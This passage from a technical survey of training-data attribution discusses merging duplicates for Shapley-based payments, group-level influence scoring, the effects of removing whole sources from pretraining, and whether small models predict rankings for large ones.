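Another option is to credit documents in the order their owners produced them. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) applies such a rule to a group of original data and two later groups derived from it. When the later groups were exact copies, they received nothing and the original group kept its full credit. When the later groups were useful transformations of the data, the rule credited them with the improvement, whereas the ordinary Shapley value gave most of that credit to the original data. The rule needs a reliable record of which document came first, and a copied web page may carry an earlier date than the original.

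### Merging duplicates before scoring them

A buyer can also merge copies into clusters, keep one representative of each, and assign credit to the clusters. Burnat and Davidson tested this on an artificial classification task with eight data providers. Without merging, a provider who duplicated examples and spread them over several accounts raised its total Shapley payment to 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly. Merging reduced the ratio to 0.96.

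The buyer must still divide each cluster's credit among its owners. An equal split among accounts brings back the original problem, because a provider with two accounts gets two shares. Dividing the credit according to the number of distinct examples each owner supplied can work better, but someone has to decide who owns the example that remains after merging.

Merging also can't stop a provider from dividing different examples among several accounts. Suppose a model needs data from both A and B, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both halves, all three accounts have a Shapley value of 1/3 and A receives 2/3 in total. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can always pay every account its exact Shapley value and prevent gains from such splitting. In their experiment, splitting data among three accounts raised a provider's payment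 to 1.60 times the honest amount. With similar examples merged, it was 1.61 times.

If the threshold for merging duplicates is too strict, it misses altered copies, and if it is too loose, it merges the work of unrelated people. A loose threshold can also put two quite different examples in one cluster because both resemble a third. When Burnat and Davidson made false merges common and divided credit equally among accounts, copying raised a provider's payment to 2.46 times what it would have earned honestly, a larger increase than copying produced without any merging.

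No single similarity threshold suits all data. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.95 protected payments for photographs but failed for news articles, because small random changes moved the articles' vectors much further apart in relative terms. The right threshold depends on the software that converts the data into vectors, which the buyer usually chooses.

That gives the buyer considerable power over who gets paid. Two newspapers that report the same event independently can look like one provider with two accounts, and Burnat and Davidson point out that the buyer can't tell from the submissions alone whether they have the same owner. A fair procedure would therefore need evidence of where documents came from, a merging rule published in advance, and a way for owners to challenge a merge.

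The scores describe the final model only if the buyer also trains it on the merged data. Burnat and Davidson merged examples only to calculate payments and did not test a final model. If the buyer trains on all the copies, those copies can still change what the model memorises, as they did in GPT-Neo, even though the payment rule treats them as one document.

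## Is attribution more reliable for documents, sources and domains than for single examples?

The effect of removing a document, source or domain is usually easier to measure than the effect of removing one example, because effects in the same direction add up while training noise stays about the same. Three to five seeds are often enough to tell two whole training corpora apart. But removing a domain may change almost nothing if other sources contain the same information, and the result always depends on how the data is grouped.

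### How the signal grows with the group

Suppose that k examples each shift the average output by δ in the same direction, and that these effects add up. Removing the whole group then shifts the output by kδ. If the standard deviation across seeds, σ, stays the same, the earlier formula for the number of runs needed with the group, and again without it, becomes

N ≈ 2 × 7.84 × (σ/kδ)²

The number of runs needed falls with the square of k. If ten examples each have an effect of σ/10, the group has an effect of σ, and 16 runs with the group and 16 without it are enough. A single example would need about 1,570 of each.

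The gain is smaller when the effects partly cancel:

| Directions of the ten effects | Group effect | Runs needed with the group |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | σ | 16 |
| Seven one way, three the other | 0.4σ | 98 |
| Random (typical size) | 0.32σ | 157 |
| Five each way | 0 | No number is enough |

If the directions are random, the typical group effect grows only with the square root of k, so the number of runs needed falls by a factor of k.

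Redundancy can make a group easier or harder to measure than the formula predicts. Removing ten copies of one text together can have a large effect even if removing any one of them has almost none. But if another source contains an eleventh copy, removing all ten may change nothing.

Experiments on whole sources also usually measure accuracy over thousands of questions, which is less noisy than the output for a single query. Some of their reliability therefore comes from averaging over many questions rather than from the size of the training group.

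### Scoring a group from one gradient

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, argue that attribution to single examples may be ill-defined because removing one example out of billions is unlikely to produce a statistically significant change in the model. Some training algorithms, such as differentially private ones, guarantee that it won't.

This is a good argument about measurement, but Ley and colleagues themselves define the leave-one-out effect as a difference between averages over training runs, and that difference exists no matter how small it is.

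Their alternative divides the training data into k non-overlapping groups and scores each group's effect on any function of the weights, such as test accuracy or a measure of fairness. Leaving out each group in turn takes k + 1 training runs per seed, instead of n + 1 for n examples.

One way to score a group without retraining is to compute a single gradient for the summed loss of all its members and use it in the influence formula in place of one example's gradient. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the result is exactly the sum of the members' influence scores. This is faster than scoring each member separately because a graphics processor can handle a batch about as fast as a single example, as long as the batch fits in memory.

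For methods that replace the Hessian with products of gradients, including TRAK, the group score only approximates that sum. If two members have gradients v and −v, their separate products add up to 2vvᵀ, but their summed gradient is zero and contributes nothing to the matrix. If the members of each group have the same gradient and all groups are the same size, summing the gradients only scales the matrix by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking unless there is damping.

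This is a reason to group examples with similar gradients. Ley and colleagues compared such clusters with random groups and with clusters based on raw features or the model's internal representations, and the gradient clusters worked best. In the most influential random groups of 64, about half of the examples had positive scores and half negative, whereas the most influential gradient cluster of that size contained only examples with positive scores.

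They also tested how well the scores find wrong labels when the lowest-scoring groups are checked first. The table gives the area under the curve that plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of data checked. Checking in random order would give 0.5. Computing times are in brackets.

| Group size | TracIn, handwritten digits | TracIn, CIFAR-10 | Influence function, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
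| 1 | 0.637 (208 s) | 0.700 (558 s) | 0.667 (2,207 s) |
| 4 | 0.646 (56 s) | 0.702 (172 s) | 0.695 (493 s) |
| 16 | 0.650 (18 s) | 0.704 (59 s) | 0.684 (187 s) |
| 64 | 0.642 (8 s) | 0.705 (32 s) | 0.605 (145 s) |
| 256 | 0.529 (6 s) | 0.707 (24 s) | 0.508 (135 s) |

Attributing to groups of 16 examples was about 9 to 12 times as fast as attributing to single examples, and no less accurate. With groups of 256, two of the three methods did little better than chance, so the best group size depends on the data and the method.

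Group scores also gave better results for discarding unimportant data, though this doesn't show that they were more accurate. After removing the lowest-scoring half of a set of credit records, a logistic regression had an accuracy of 72.6% with groups of 256 and 56.3% with single-example TracIn scores. Large groups blur the differences between examples, which makes the choice of what to remove closer to random, and random removal may do little harm. A comparison with random removal would help to settle this.

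### Adding up scores or removing the source

The sum of the scores of a source's documents can differ from the effect of removing the source and retraining. The sum includes the errors in the individual scores and omits interactions among the source's documents and between them and the rest of the data.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) shows how strongly whole sources can interact. It compares a base model with Norwegian language models trained with different additional texts. Adding nonfiction books improved average performance by 3.22%, and adding newspapers improved it by 6.37%. Adding both improved it by 6.52%, well below the 9.59% sum of the separate gains.

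The value of the nonfiction books depends on what else is in the data. Adding them to the base model's data gives a gain of 3.22 percentage points, but only 0.15 points if the newspapers are already there. Someone who measured their effect by removing them from the combined data would conclude that they hardly matter.

### Are rankings of groups more stable?

Bouadi and colleagues recorded how they had generated each of their 5,000 synthetic tables. Some tables had missing values, for example, and others contained a "shortcut", a misleading pattern that predicts the answer. This let them average influence scores by generating mechanism and compare the rankings across seeds and checkpoints:

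| Method | Correlation between rankings of tasks | Correlation between rankings of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similar internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The improvement is consistent but modest. Averaging scores within a group reduces noise, but it also shrinks the real differences between groups, so it doesn't automatically make a ranking more stable. With random groups and independent noise, both would shrink at the same rate and the correlation would stay the same. The correlation rises only if the members of a group share something that affects their scores.

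Even a small effect shared by a mechanism's tasks should make the averages much more reliable, though. Suppose single scores have a correlation of 0.85, each mechanism covers 500 tasks, and the mechanism explains 1% of the stable differences between tasks. If the noise were independent between tasks, the averages would have a correlation of about 0.97. The measured 0.91 suggests that the mechanisms explain even less than 1%, or that a change of seed or checkpoint shifts the scores of many related tasks together, which adds shared noise that averaging can't remove.

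A mechanism that is common among high-scoring tasks is also not necessarily the one whose removal has the largest effect. Bouadi and colleagues found that tasks with shortcuts were 1.81 times as common in the top 5% of TracIn scores as in the whole dataset, and 1.60 times as common in the top 5% of influence function scores. But when they removed each method's highest-scoring shortcut tasks and retrained, removing the influence function's tasks had the larger effect.

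### What happens when a domain is missing?

Pretraining experiments show how large the effects of sources are compared with training noise. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes and with three seeds. The corpora include versions of Dolma, an open text collection, with code, Reddit or other parts removed. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on a benchmark had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between seeds.

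Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what happens when websites withdraw their text. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version of a web corpus. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 42.5% with all the sites, 42.8% without those that had opted out of crawling, and 42.6% when they also removed 1,158 news publishers.

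If each benchmark has a standard deviation of two points and the noise is independent, the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.63 points. The difference in this average between two single runs then has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. A loss of several points is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of half a point.

Fan and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to republished text. Before they removed the opted-out sites, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a *New York Times* article, and afterwards 0.267% did. Removing a publisher's website therefore doesn't remove every copy of the text in its articles.

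Medical sites seemed to matter more. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and trained it for another 100 billion. Including the opted-out medical sites in this last stage raised accuracy on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, accuracy on the same test was 57.0% with those sites and 57.4% without them, so the evidence is weak without more seeds.

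Changing the whole corpus can have a clearer effect. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages, with five seeds for each. A 400-million-parameter model had an average benchmark score of 0.154 with the first method and 0.142 with the second, a difference of about 3.3 standard deviations. Every run with the first method scored higher than every run with the second. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares three ways of choosing pretraining text in four settings, with three seeds in each. The best method's lead was larger than the margin of error in all four.

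Adding a whole corpus can still change a model's score less than changing the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and built several new corpora to improve the models' accuracy. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe.

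The table compares these effects with the noise. The last column applies the run-count formula, which underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small.

| Change | Effect divided by standard deviation across seeds | Runs needed with each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning method (*ReScraper*) | 3.3 | 2 or 3 |
| Largest data or recipe effect (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 1.4 | 8 |
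| A smaller effect in the same study | 0.7 | 30 |
| Removing opted-out sites (Fan and colleagues) | about 0.5 | 70 |

How much a source matters also depends on the output being measured. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes short training runs on Pashto text that each left out one group of sources. Removing web pages harmed the model's prediction of missing words the most. Wikipedia made up only 0.7% of the documents, but removing it lowered the model's score for recognising names from roughly 20% to 10.3%.

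Domains can be as redundant with each other as documents are. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests how well a language model detects changes to its own internal activity after training on preference data from eight domains. The model's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 14.4 percentage points with all eight domains and 8.3 to 14.2 points with one removed. Training on the multilingual data alone gave 14.9 points, so that domain looks sufficient on this measure, although the paper concludes that no single domain is necessary or sufficient.

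### Do small and large models agree?

Developers can rarely retrain a large model without each source, so they often test the effect of removing a source on small models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and the other four were chosen by selection methods. For each test, they correlated the small models' losses across the datasets with those of 760-million-parameter models.

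The correlation was generally high, even for 57-million-parameter models that used 175 times less computation. Some small models did no better than random guessing on a task, but their losses showed which datasets would help the large models with it. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were poor predictors on two question-answering tests. Agreement on individual test questions was better for a common-sense benchmark than for reading comprehension.

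These ten datasets differ a lot, which makes it easier for small and large models to agree. Removing one publisher from a large corpus is a subtler change, so a high correlation across these datasets doesn't show that small models can predict its effect. Each dataset also had only one model of each size.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to compute TRAK scores for single training images. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score for predicting the largest model's outputs was already low, at 0.21, and fell only to 0.19 with classifiers 1,000 times smaller.

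In Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, ranking corpora by the performance of 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two corpora for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. That accuracy doesn't limit how much performance a developer could lose by following the ranking. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) derives the worst case for such comparisons. Even if a ranking of 25 corpora gets only one of the 300 pairs wrong, it could place a far worse runner-up above the best corpus. Real corpora usually have closer scores, so typical losses should be much smaller.

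Training settings can also reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 datasets, six of which each left out one domain of the Pile. They tuned the large models' settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

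To explain this, they approximate how one training step with learning rate η changes the validation loss:

change ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient, and b measures the curvature of the validation loss in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 4. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0088. With η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so B now looks better.

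### What a larger unit costs

How documents are grouped can change the conclusion. In the Norwegian experiments, adding fiction lowered average performance by 1.40%, while adding nonfiction raised it. A single score for "books" would hide this difference. Grouping the same documents by publisher, topic or language can also give different answers. Some natural categories overlap. For example, a synthetic table can have both missing values and a shortcut, so removing all the tables with shortcuts also removes some with missing values.

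Removing a large group also changes the amount of data. If a source supplies 20% of the text, training for the same number of passes means 20% fewer steps. Training for the same number of steps means the model sees each remaining document 25% more often. If there is enough other text, it can replace what was removed, as Fan and colleagues did by training every model on 100 billion tokens. They therefore measured the difference between the effect of the opted-out sites and the effect of the text that replaced them, and this difference could be close to zero even if both are useful.

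Developers sometimes increase a source's share of the training data to make its effect easier to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes small test runs in which half of the data came from the source being tested and half from an established mixture. If effects grew in proportion to a source's share, raising that share from 1% to 50% would make the signal 50 times as strong and cut the number of runs needed to detect it by a factor of 2,500. But a source with diminishing returns may look much less useful per document at 50% than at 1%, and a poor source may do harm at 50% that it would never do in the final mixture.

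A group score also doesn't divide the credit within the group. If removing a newspaper lowers a model's score on some test by ten points, one journalist's work may account for nine of them, or a hundred journalists may have contributed equally. Dividing the credit by word count would treat these cases alike. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that some payments can work through blanket licences, which may not need fine-grained attribution. But a writer who wants recognition as an expert needs credit for specific work, and a publisher that negotiates for the whole newspaper may want to share the money differently than its writers do.
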